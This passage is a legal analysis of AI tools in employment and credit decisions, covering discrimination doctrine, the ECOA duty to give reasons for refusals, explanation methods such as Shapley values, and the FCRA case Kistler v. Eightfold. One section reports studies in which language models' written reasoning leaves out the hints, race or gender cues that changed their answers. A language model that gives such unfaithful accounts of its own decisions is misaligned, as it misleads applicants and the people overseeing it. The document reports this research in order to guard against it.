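Group cases make individual proof easier. Under *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), once plaintiffs prove that an employer discriminated as a regular practice, the employer must show that it had lawful reasons for rejecting each person. But plaintiffs must first prove intent. The Court said that judges can sometimes infer intent from differences in treatment alone, which helps anyone relying on an audit.

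Many newer models slightly favour Black and female applicants in audits, so a white man could make the same but-for argument, which civil rights groups may not expect. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that plaintiffs from majority groups do not need stronger evidence than anyone else. A court would therefore have to treat his claim like Lakisha's, accepting the argument from both if it decides that causation is enough and rejecting it from both if it requires a human motive.

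### When the employer knows and carries on

Knowing about a disparity does not by itself prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for military veterans, although legislators knew it would mostly benefit men. The Court asked whether legislators had adopted it "because of" the harm to women or merely "in spite of" it. Judge Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in *Mobley* on similar grounds.

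The employer's knowledge should matter, however. An employer whose records show that a licence requirement excludes more women knows that a neutral rule has unequal results, as in *Feeney*. But if its own audit shows that changing only the name lowers the score, it knows that the score itself depends on race. If it keeps rejecting people with that score, it resembles the Los Angeles pension department, which knew it was treating women differently and thought it had a good reason.

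Stephanie Bornstein's *Reckless Discrimination* (2017) goes further and argues that an employer should be liable for intentional discrimination if it recklessly disregards the likely effects of implicit bias when it could easily reduce them. Courts have not adopted this as a general rule, but recklessness already affects how much an employer pays. A Title VII plaintiff who has proved intentional discrimination can win punitive damages if the employer acted with reckless indifference to her rights, and an older worker can win double back pay for a wilful violation.

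Employers will usually say that they relied on the tool in good faith. Creel and Rynarzewska warn that jurors may not believe them, citing Pew Research Center data in which more than eight in ten American adults were concerned about bias in AI hiring decisions. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), a jury that disbelieves the employer's reason may infer discrimination without further evidence of motive.

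That argument is strong against an employer that was warned and weaker against one that wasn't. If an employer says it rejected Lakisha because she scored 6, and it did, then its reason is true even if the score was biased. A juror's general distrust of AI does not make that reason false. An internal email saying that the tool marks down Black names would change the case, because the employer could no longer claim it had no reason to suspect a problem.

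This gives a careless employer some incentive not to test. An employer that does test can reduce its risk by correcting the tool for future applicants, within the limits that *Ricci* sets. If it does nothing, the applicant will need evidence of when the test was run, who saw the result and what they decided. After the privilege ruling in *Mobley*, an employer may be able to withhold tests that its lawyers directed, so evidence of what it knew may have to come from ordinary emails, complaints from recruiters and messages to the vendor.

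## Can a lender explain a refusal made with a language model?

Lenders must give their reasons when they refuse an application. A lender that lets a language model decide and copies the model's explanation into the refusal letter runs a serious risk of breaking this rule, because in experiments models often fail to mention what changed their answers. The risk is lower if the lender uses the model only to pull facts out of an application and scores those facts with a fixed formula, or if a loan officer makes the decision and records why. No court appears to have ruled on a refusal letter that explains a language model's decision.

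### The duty to give reasons

Section 1691(d) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2011), part of ECOA, requires lenders to explain refusals. A lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it turns her down, it can either send its reasons with the refusal or tell her that she may ask for them. If it chooses the second option, Regulation B gives her 60 days to ask and the lender 30 days to reply. A lender must also give reasons when it closes a customer's account, refuses to raise her credit limit or makes her terms worse.

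Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires a lender to give specific principal reasons for a refusal and bars it from simply citing its internal standards. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled against a lender that had told a car buyer only that his credit references were insufficient.

The CFPB's official commentary on that section, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no required number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender must name a principal reason even when its connection to repayment is unclear, and the commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, led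 to an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

Congress added these requirements in 1976 because it expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain themselves, and because applicants who know why they were refused can improve their finances or correct a mistake. The stated reason has to be true to serve either aim.

### Two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In the 2022 circular, it concluded that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. It also warned in a footnote that many explanation techniques only approximate a complex model, and that a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

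Many lenders give their reasons on sample forms that include a checklist of common ones. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not tick the closest box if the real reason is something else. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, it would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, and "purchasing history" would be too vague.

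The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) covered dozens of documents and gave general reasons. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance costs, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it thought nobody had good grounds to rely on documents that were generally non-binding. It criticised some of its past interpretations as going beyond the statutes, but did not cite either circular as an example.

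The duty to explain a refusal comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so it survives the withdrawal of the guidance. But applicants lost a clear statement that these rules apply to AI, and the guidance's examples about professions and shopping now carry less weight. Those examples still have some support in the regulation, under which a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references". Lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in consumer cases (NCLC, 2025), though a judge may find it less persuasive now that the agency has abandoned it.

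The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed disparate impact, did not change section 1002.9, but bank regulators have been rewriting their own guidance. The OCC left generative AI out of its April 2026 guidance on models. At the same time, it rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring and said that regulators would ask the public about banks' use of generative AI. In September, state bank regulators set out how examiners may assess AI, including generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). In November, the advocacy group Better Markets complained that an OCC framework on AI ignored the fair lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports.

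### Reasons from a scorecard

The duty is fairly easy to meet with a traditional scorecard. Suppose a lender awards points for four attributes and approves anyone who scores at least 150 out of 200, and an applicant scores 125.

| Attribute | Maximum | Her points | Below maximum | Average of people who just passed | Below that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent late payments | 75 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 30 |
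| Share of credit limits used | 55 | 35 | 20 | 32 | 0 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 30 | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 30 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Compared with the maximum, she lost 45 points for late payments, 20 for using too much of her credit limits and 10 for a short credit history. The lender would list the reasons in that order. She lost nothing for recent applications, so they cannot be a reason.

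But the two methods that the commentary names use averages instead of the maximum. One compares her with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. The last two columns of the table use the first method. She is 30 points below the average for late payments and 5 below for credit history, but she scored slightly better than average on credit use. A letter that compared her with the maximum would give credit use as the second most important reason, even though people who used slightly more of their limits were approved.

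Lenders may use another method only if its results are substantially similar to those of the two named methods. In this example, the lender would have trouble defending the maximum as its basis for comparison. The arithmetic is simple either way, and anyone with the scorecard can repeat it.

### Reasons from a machine-learning model

Newer credit models combine hundreds of inputs in ways that can't be reduced to a points table. Many lenders explain these models' scores with Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. In credit, the method gives each of an applicant's attributes a share of the difference between her score and a reference score.

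For an attribute *i* out of *n*, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of the other attributes, |S| is the number of attributes in it, and v(S) is the model's score when those attributes have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The method changes the attributes from their reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when attribute *i* is changed.

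Suppose a typical approved applicant scores 70. Her score falls to 60 with the refused applicant's income, 55 with the refused applicant's debt, and 30 with both. Changing income first lowers the score by 10 points, and changing it second lowers it by 25, so income's Shapley value, the average of the two, is −17.5. Changing debt lowers the score by 15 points if done first and 30 if done second, so its Shapley value is −22.5. Together they account for the whole 40-point gap, and the lender would list debt first.

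The answer depends on choices that the formula leaves open. The reference could be the average applicant or one who barely passed, as with the scorecard. Correlated inputs cause more trouble. A model might use income and ignore rent, although people with low incomes tend to pay low rents. One version of the method fills in unknown attributes with values that usually go together, so it can attribute part of the refusal to rent because rent is correlated with income. Another version fills in each attribute separately and gives rent a value of zero, but it may test the model on implausible people, such as someone who earns $20,000 and pays $48,000 in rent. The second version fits the law better because the commentary requires factors that the lender actually scored.

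A counterfactual explanation instead identifies a change that would have reversed the decision. If the pass mark in the example is 50, the refused applicant would pass with a typical income (scoring 55) or with typical debts (scoring 60). Either change explains the refusal, and the lender has to decide which counts as smaller, although one is in dollars of income and the other in dollars of debt. If the pass mark is 65, the applicant would need both changes to pass. The Shapley values are the same for both pass marks.

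These methods also disagree in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular techniques often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. A lender can still defend its choice if it picks one method in advance and checks the results against the model. Choosing a method for each applicant would let the lender pick the most convenient reason.

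### What breaks with a language model

These techniques all start from a list of attributes, but a language model that reads a whole loan file has no such list. Its output may depend on the applicant's income, but also on the tone of her letter, a spelling mistake or the name of her employer. If she was refused because her letter was badly written, the law would require the lender to tell her so.

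Free text can also contain the same fact several times. Suppose a recent job loss shows up in an applicant's payslips, her bank statement and her covering letter. If an analyst deletes only one of these, the model will probably still refuse her, and the analyst might conclude that the job loss made no difference. Testing every combination of deletions quickly becomes impractical, since a file with 20 passages has more than a million combinations.

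Regulation B's definitions don't fit lending decisions made by a language model well. The regulation defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants mechanically on key attributes and has a sound statistical basis, and it calls every other system judgmental. A general-purpose model that reads a file and returns a verdict is probably judgmental. Under the commentary, the reasons for a refusal by a judgmental system must relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but no person reviews the file when the model decides. Despite this gap in the wording, the lender must still follow the general rule that reasons be accurate.

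Lenders should be suspicious of a language model's own explanation for refusing a loan, because the model produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what drove the decision. An explanation written after the decision cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written beforehand may shape the decision, but the decision may also depend on something that the reasoning leaves out.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of credit explanations written by language models, points out that fluent writing makes an unfounded reason more persuasive. A loan officer who reads "high debt relative to income" has no cause to doubt it, especially if the applicant does have a lot of debt.

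### Does the stated reasoning match the decision?

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by changing a prompt in a way that alters the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions. They either rearranged the worked examples so that the correct answer was always "A" or added a remark suggesting a particular answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on the tasks they used. Of the 426 explanations they read for answers that followed the bias, only one mentioned it.

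Those models are long obsolete, and newer ones reason at length before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions, including a professor's supposed opinion and an answer hidden in the file's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. For many kinds of hint the rate was below 20%, the figure that later papers such as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) usually cite.

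Results from 2026 are better but uneven. Young (2026) evaluated 12 open models and found rates of faithful reasoning from 39.7% to 89.9%, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Researchers disagree about the effect of a common method that rewards models for correct answers. Chen and colleagues found that it made reasoning more faithful at first and then stopped helping, while in a 2026 result described in the same paper, it lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

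Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, and in 500 cases a detail such as the applicant's address tipped the decision. If the model's reasoning mentioned such details 89.9% of the time, about 50 refusal letters based on it would leave out a decisive factor. At 39.7%, about 300 would, and in either case the lender could not tell which ones.

That calculation uses rates from exam questions in which researchers planted one strong hint. A loan file has many weaker influences, and nobody seems to have measured how often models leave them out when explaining real refusals. Some tests were also narrow. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that an earlier study, which found reasoning models much more faithful than older ones, used only one kind of hint on one exam. The closest evidence from a realistic decision is Karvonen and Marks' résumé experiment, in which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when an applicant's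 race or gender changed and never mentioned either.

Researchers also test a model's written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, and then letting the model finish. If a lender changed "income of $30,000" to "income of $90,000" in the reasoning and the model still refused the loan, income was probably not the real reason. This test takes little compute, but it checks only the reasons the model wrote down, so it would miss a decisive factor that the model never mentioned.

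### A true reason can be incomplete

An accurate explanation may still leave the applicant no better off. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested this with 20 language models that explained refusals under written rules. The rules covered public benefits, such as food assistance and student aid, and computer access control. None concerned credit, but they were exact, so a program could calculate every reason for each refusal, an advantage a credit test would lack.

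In an invented example, a family applied for public housing with too much in savings and a home of its own, either of which disqualified it. A model correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit. If the family spent down its savings and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

In six of the seven rule systems, when a refusal had at least two reasons that the applicant's request did not hold constant, addressing only one correct reason almost never reversed it. When refusals had several reasons, explanations from small open models gave applicants enough facts to reapply successfully 23% to 70% of the time. Explanations from the leading commercial models did so 92% to 99% of the time, but 84% on average when there were four or more separate reasons.

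Checking whether the reasons were true did not reveal the problem. When Arunkumar V asked other language models to judge the explanations, they gave 84% to 89% of them high marks for correctness. One judge was much better at detecting the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Gemma-4-31B's success rate at explaining decisions also fell from 97% to 58% when it couldn't see the rules. A model that writes refusal letters for a credit system it cannot inspect is in the same position.

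The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require a lender to tell applicants how to get approved. But a lender may not leave out a principal reason for a refusal, so if two facts each led to it, the letter should name both. The advice in Regulation B's official commentary to give no more than four reasons can conflict with this rule when an applicant has six separate problems. That advice is not a binding limit, and the lender could also add that other factors counted against the applicant.

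### Letting the model read while a scorecard decides

The safest way for a lender to use a language model is to have it extract specific facts, such as monthly income, the number of late payments in the past two years and months in the current job, and leave the decision to a scorecard that awards points for them. The reasons for a refusal then come from the scorecard, as they would if a clerk had typed in the figures, so the lender can meet the statute as easily as before.

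Extraction errors are the main weakness. If the model gets each item right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 21% of applications with 12 items contain at least one mistake. A lender can reduce these errors by having the model return the passage it took each figure from, then using an ordinary program to check that the figure appears there. The letter could also print the figure. Regulation B does not require that, but an applicant who reads "income: $2,100 a month" will notice an error that she would miss if the letter only said "income".

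The items have to be facts. If the lender asked the model to rate "financial responsibility" from 1 to 10 and put the rating into the scorecard, the scorecard would show that the rating lowered the score, but nobody would know what lowered the rating. "Financial responsibility" would also be too vague for the letter, as "insufficient projected income" was in the CFPB's example.

Lenders gain less from using a language model this way, because they give up whatever it might learn from the rest of the text, which is the main appeal of systems such as LendNova.

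Some lenders may keep an ordinary machine-learning model and use a language model only to turn its Shapley values into readable prose. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an invented example, in which negative values count against the applicant. Her credit score of 580 has a value of −0.35, her income of $28,000 has −0.25, her $10,000 of debt has −0.15, and her time in her job has +0.10. The chatbot correctly names the credit score as the biggest factor. When she asks about earning more, it says that with an income of around $50,000 the effect "might shift closer to 0", but this is a guess unless someone reruns the credit model with the new income.

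Studies of this approach distinguish between preserving a ranking of factors that the model receives and working out the ranking itself. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) examines how well language models do each. A lender should want the model to do only the first. Common precautions are to show the model just the top few factors and forbid it to invent numbers. A simpler precaution is to print a fixed phrase for each factor without using a language model, since the law accepts plain labels such as "length of credit history".

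### Removing a fact and running the model again

A lender that wants the model to decide could test the reasons for a refusal before sending them. It would replace the facts in the file with typical values, one at a time, and run the model several times for each change. Suppose the model refuses the original file in 19 of 20 runs. It refuses in 4 runs when the overdrafts are removed, 12 when the income is typical, and 18 when there is no employment gap. The lender would give overdrafts as the first reason and income as the second, and treat the small change for the employment gap as noise.

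The method fails if two facts are each enough on their own to cause a refusal. Changing only one would leave the result at about 19 out of 20, so the lender could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The lender would also have to change facts in pairs. Ten facts make 45 pairs, so testing each fact and each pair 20 times takes 1,100 runs for each refused applicant. That is feasible for a mortgage but harder to justify for a store card.

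When the lender removes a fact to test its effect, it must change every passage that reveals the fact, as with the job loss, and use the same prompt and model version as in the original decision. To test whether style or tone affected the decision, it could rewrite the file in neutral language with the facts unchanged. If the decision changes, the listed facts don't fully explain the refusal.

A lender could reasonably argue that this satisfies the statute, because replacing an applicant's value with a typical one resembles the commentary's comparison with average scores, and Regulation B does not require one particular method. A court would probably want the lender to check its approximations, as the CFPB's footnote describes. The lender could take a sample of refusals, change only the factors it gave as reasons, and count how many become approvals. If 95% do, it has good evidence that its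 letters are accurate, but if only 50% do, it should not be using the model to refuse people.

The model's own explanation can still suggest reasons to test. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares a language model's stated reasons with Shapley values, which it calculates by shuffling the model's inputs. A mismatch suggests that the explanation may be wrong, although the Shapley values are themselves approximate.

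### Having a person decide

A lender can also leave the decision to a loan officer who uses the model to find or summarise information. Under the commentary, the officer's reasons must relate to the factors she reviewed, so if she reads the file, decides, and writes down her reasons, the lender can send those to the applicant.

When a lender decides in several stages, its reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If a model rejects everyone below a cutoff and an officer sees only the rest, the lender still has to explain the model's decision to the applicants the model rejected. If the officer reviews borderline cases after the model has scored them and turns someone down, the reasons must come from both stages.

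The officer must also make the decision herself. The 528 people who screened résumés in the experiment largely followed biased recommendations, and the official who cancelled humanities grants copied ChatGPT's answers into his lists. An officer who sees "refuse: unstable income" before she opens the file may record the model's reason as her own. The lender could ask for her view first and show her the model's recommendation afterwards. It could then see from its records how often she changed her mind.

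Explaining a refusal is harder when the officer relied on a model's summary of the application. Suppose the summary leaves out an applicant's savings, and the officer refuses her for "insufficient savings". The refusal letter accurately reports what the officer considered, so it probably meets the duty to give reasons, though the decision was wrong. The letter still serves its purpose if the applicant notices the error and sends in her bank statement.

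The approaches that fit the existing rules most clearly are a scorecard that uses extracted facts and a real decision by an officer. Rerunning a model to test its reasons could also meet the rules, but the lender would have to argue this from first principles. Copying the model's unverified explanation into the letter is the hardest to defend, even if most of the explanations are right, because the duty to explain applies to each applicant separately.

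### Who would find out?

A false reason in a refusal letter is difficult for an applicant to detect, because the letter will usually mention something that is true of her and she cannot see whether the model would have approved her with a different address. In a case it settled in 2025, Massachusetts alleged that the student lender Earnest sent inaccurate refusal notices, but state investigators can demand records that a borrower cannot.

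Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months, along with the recorded information used to evaluate them and the statements of reasons. A prompt and the model's output appear to count as recorded information, so a lender that deletes them risks violating the rule. An expert with those records and the same version of the model could run the applicant's file again and check the stated reason, but with the records alone she could only check whether the letter matches the model's output.

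An applicant who proves a violation can recover her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Regulation B excuses a faulty notice that results from an inadvertent error, such as a computer malfunction, if the lender maintained reasonable procedures to prevent it. Lenders will probably raise this defence when a model produces a false reason for a refusal. The defence should protect a lender that tested the model's reasons and missed a rare mistake, but not one that never checked whether those reasons were true.

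## Must job applicants and tenants be told how they were scored?

Lenders must explain a refusal, but neither Title VII nor the Fair Housing Act gives rejected applicants a right to reasons. Federal law therefore doesn't require most employers and landlords to tell applicants how a language model scored them. The main exception is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which gives people rights over reports that an outside company supplies about them. Applicants can find out where a report came from and correct mistakes in it, but the employer or landlord still doesn't have to explain its decision. The central question in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is whether an AI hiring score counts as such a report. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on it.

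### What counts as a consumer report

Under the act, a consumer report is a communication from a consumer reporting agency about a person's credit, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". It must be used, or expected to be used, in deciding whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose the act permits, including renting a home. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties".

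A model's output easily meets the subject-matter requirement, since a statement that an applicant is reliable describes a personal characteristic. Most disputes concern the second definition, especially who evaluated the information and whether that company meant to supply reports to others. An employer that investigates applicants for its own use isn't a reporting agency. Littler's *The CFPB Cautions Employers About Using Technology to Track, Assess, and Evaluate* explains that the act also doesn't govern every paid exchange of personal information between businesses.

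### From consent to refusal

Before an employer gets a report on a job applicant from a background-check company, it must tell her that it wants the report, in a document that contains nothing else, and get her written permission. It must also certify to the company that it has done this, that it will follow the later steps, and that it won't use the report to break equal opportunity laws. The applicant can refuse, but the act does not require the employer to consider her without the report.

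If the employer plans to reject her even partly because of the report, it must first send her a copy and a summary of her rights. She then has a chance to show that the company confused her with someone else, although the act does not set a minimum wait before the employer can reject her. After rejecting her, the employer must notify her of the company's name, her right to a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days, and her right to dispute errors. The company normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and must correct or delete anything wrong or that it cannot verify.

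Tenants get less protection than job applicants. A landlord does not have to give a separate disclosure, obtain written consent or send a copy of the report before refusing someone. A rejected tenant may first hear of the report when the notice arrives, and by then someone else may have the apartment. If the landlord never sends the notice, the tenant usually can't sue over the missing notice.

### What the notice leaves out

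The notice must say that the reporting company did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The act does not require the employer or landlord to give those reasons either, though some newer state laws go further. If a report shows both an old conviction and a gap in employment, the applicant learns that the report counted against her but not which item did.

A copy of the report is still useful when it lists facts that she can check. If the report is a score, her copy may contain little more than "2.5 out of 5". She can ask the company for her file, including most of its sources, but the act lets the company withhold "risk scores or predictors", and a hiring or tenant score would probably count as a predictor. A job applicant should still see her score in the copy that the employer sends before rejecting her, but a tenant might never see hers.

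Ordinary credit scores are an exception. A landlord who refuses someone partly because of one must disclose the score and the main factors that hurt it. A specialised tenant score, such as the one SafeRent gave Mary Louis, probably falls outside this rule, because the act defines a credit score as a score that lenders use to predict how people will handle credit.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience, and Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager, sued Eightfold in a California state court on January 20, 2026. *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, an analysis by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, said the case could be the first to argue that an AI hiring tool can violate the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Kistler had applied for two senior jobs at PayPal through a page with Eightfold's name in its web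 address. Bhaumik had applied to Microsoft for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. They did not sue PayPal or Microsoft.

Kistler and Bhaumik, in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, allege that Eightfold scores how well each applicant fits a job from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Their account of the method comes from a post by an Eightfold engineer. First, a language model turns the résumé and the job description into a form that software can compare, which lets the software recognise similar jobs with different titles. The software then measures features such as shared skills, seniority and resemblance to employees who did well in the job. It combines these into a prediction, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs whose outcomes are known. Employers typically look only at the highest scorers.

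Under the FCRA, the sources of the information matter more than how the score is calculated. The complaint cites Eightfold's privacy policy as evidence that the company adds data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow and infers traits such as attitudes and intelligence. The two women also allege that Eightfold collected their location and web-tracking data, but this is only their belief. The complaint does not identify a false statement about either of them.

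Their first claim is that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without getting the required certification from employers or telling employers about their duties. This would help explain why neither woman received a disclosure or a copy of her report. A wilful violation of the FCRA carries damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, so a class of one million applicants could claim $100 million to $1 billion, plus possible punitive damages.

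The second claim relies on a similar California statute, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which requires employers to tell applicants which company is preparing the report and what it will investigate. People who sue individually under that law can recover at least $10,000, but this minimum does not apply to class actions. The third claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, treats the same violations as unfair business practices. It could lead to a court order and the return of money, but not damages.

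Eightfold moved the case to federal court and in April asked for its dismissal. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argued that the FCRA does not apply to software that analyses information people provide, for employers' internal use. In its July reply, Eightfold denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

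That denial should not end the case yet, because the judge must assume for now, as in *Mobley*, that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The argument about internal use is stronger. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the Ninth Circuit considered software from the mortgage company Fannie Mae that had wrongly reported a couple's short sale as a foreclosure. It held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because it was the lenders who used the software to evaluate borrowers. That ruling binds the court hearing *Kistler*. The plaintiffs can reply that Fannie Mae worked with credit reports the lenders had obtained and bought many of the resulting loans itself, while Eightfold allegedly gathers its own data and sells the results to others.

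Polenberg (2026), a business trial lawyer, sensibly proposes in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* that courts ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report, and who controlled the system. He also argues that AI tools differ from reporting agencies because they produce output only when a user activates them. This is less convincing, since a credit bureau also issues a report only when a lender asks for one. His comparison of AI tools to database software fits a vendor that stores applications better than one that grades them.

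### The CFPB's circular on worker scores

The CFPB's *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (October 2024) concluded that the FCRA often governs scores that employers get from third parties. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024), the bureau thought that a company might count as a reporting agency if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers. The same could be true of a company that generated the scores from public data or its other customers' data. *CFPB Warns of FCRA Implications Associated with the Use of Workplace Tracking* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, described this as extending a definition that had traditionally applied to credit bureaus and background-check vendors.

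The point about training data could affect almost every vendor that trains its own scoring model on people's careers. It has some support in the act, which refers to information "on consumers" without saying that they must be the people in the report. But a vendor that builds on a general-purpose model usually has not collected the training data, and the model provider did not collect it to report on anyone. The point about outside data is more persuasive when the data describes the applicant herself, because the employer is then buying information that she did not supply.

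The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with its other circular on credit refusals, according to FindLaw. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) noted that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The statute has not changed.

The withdrawal may affect how much Eightfold would have to pay if it lost. Only wilful violations lead to statutory or punitive damages, and in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a company does not act recklessly if it follows a reasonable but mistaken reading of the act. Kistler and Bhaumik point to published guidance, including the circular, as evidence that Eightfold knew better. But they give specific dates only for applications made after the CFPB withdrew the circular.

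The plaintiffs could cite *Syed v. M-I* (2017), in which the Ninth Circuit found a wilful violation even though no appeals court had ruled on the issue, because the statute was clear. But that case concerned the rule that an employer's disclosure must stand alone, which is much clearer than the definition of a reporting agency. A court could therefore rule that the act applies to Eightfold but that any violation wasn't wilful, in which case Eightfold could owe very little.

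### Four ways to use a language model

The act most likely applies to a vendor that adds outside data about an applicant. Suppose a vendor combines an applicant's résumé with her LinkedIn and GitHub pages and what she told another employer last year, then has a language model write a profile and a score. The vendor has assembled and evaluated information from several sources and sold the result for use in hiring. In 2011, FTC staff treated Social Intelligence, a company that searched applicants' social media for employers, as a consumer reporting agency. Doing the same work with a language model should not change that treatment. The case for coverage is weaker if the vendor used outside data only to train the model and added nothing about this applicant.

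A vendor that scores only what the applicant submitted is a closer case, but the act probably doesn't apply, at least in the Ninth Circuit. The applicant's best argument is that the definition covers "assembling or evaluating", so a vendor could qualify without gathering anything. But under *Zabriskie*, the employer using the software may be the evaluator. The act also excludes reports that contain only information about the reporting company's own dealings with the person. In *Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015), a federal judge in California relied partly on this exclusion to dismiss a suit over a feature that helped employers find an applicant's former colleagues, since users had given LinkedIn their work histories.

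However, if the software scores an applicant by comparing her career with millions of others, it adds a judgment that she never supplied, so the exclusion may not apply. A court could also follow the reasoning in *Mobley* that employers delegate screening to the vendor, which would make it harder to describe the vendor as only the maker of a tool, although the two cases involve different statutes.

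An employer that pastes résumés into a general chatbot almost certainly does not need to follow the act's rules on consumer reports, because it evaluates applicants for itself and the model provider does not run its service to sell reports about people. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a man alleged that a search service had given an employer a false record of a theft conviction. The federal appeals court in New York held that a company is a reporting agency only if it intends to furnish consumer reports. Thomson Reuters had forbidden customers to use the service for hiring and had taken steps to enforce that rule. A model provider whose policy permits résumé screening under conditions has weaker evidence that it lacks this intent, but it still isn't selling information about applicants.

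The act still applies to any background report that the employer pastes in with the résumé. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* argues that the duties can apply whether a recruiter or a machine-learning model uses the report.

An employer that uses its own agent to search the web for information about an applicant is probably also outside the act, like a recruiter who looks up the applicant's name. A vendor that sells the search as a service and chooses the sources looks much more like Social Intelligence. The employer also needs to control which sources its agent uses, because the agent might buy a criminal record from a background-check company without the recruiter's knowledge. The employer should have the applicant's consent before any such purchase.

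Free-to-search profile sites are harder to classify. If a site forbids using its profiles for hiring and an employer's agent uses them anyway, neither the site nor the employer may owe the applicant anything under the act. A site that seeks out employers takes a greater risk. Spokeo, which sells profiles of people, paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle FTC allegations that it had marketed them to recruiters without following the act.

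The same reasoning applies to landlords. A landlord who pastes a rental application into a chatbot isn't a reporting agency, but a tenant-screening company that uses a language model to summarise eviction records still is. Even Polenberg lists tenant screening among the businesses that legislators had in mind.

### When the model gets a fact wrong

A language model might write that an applicant was dismissed from a job she left voluntarily, or attribute to her the conviction of someone with the same name. If the company supplying that statement is a reporting agency, the FCRA treats the error as it would a clerk's. The company must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". It does not have to guarantee accuracy, so an applicant who sues must show that the procedures were inadequate and that the false statement harmed her.

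A vendor that knows its model sometimes invents facts would have trouble defending a process with no checks. It could compare each factual statement with its source, as a lender can do with figures a model extracts, and match public records by date of birth as well as name.

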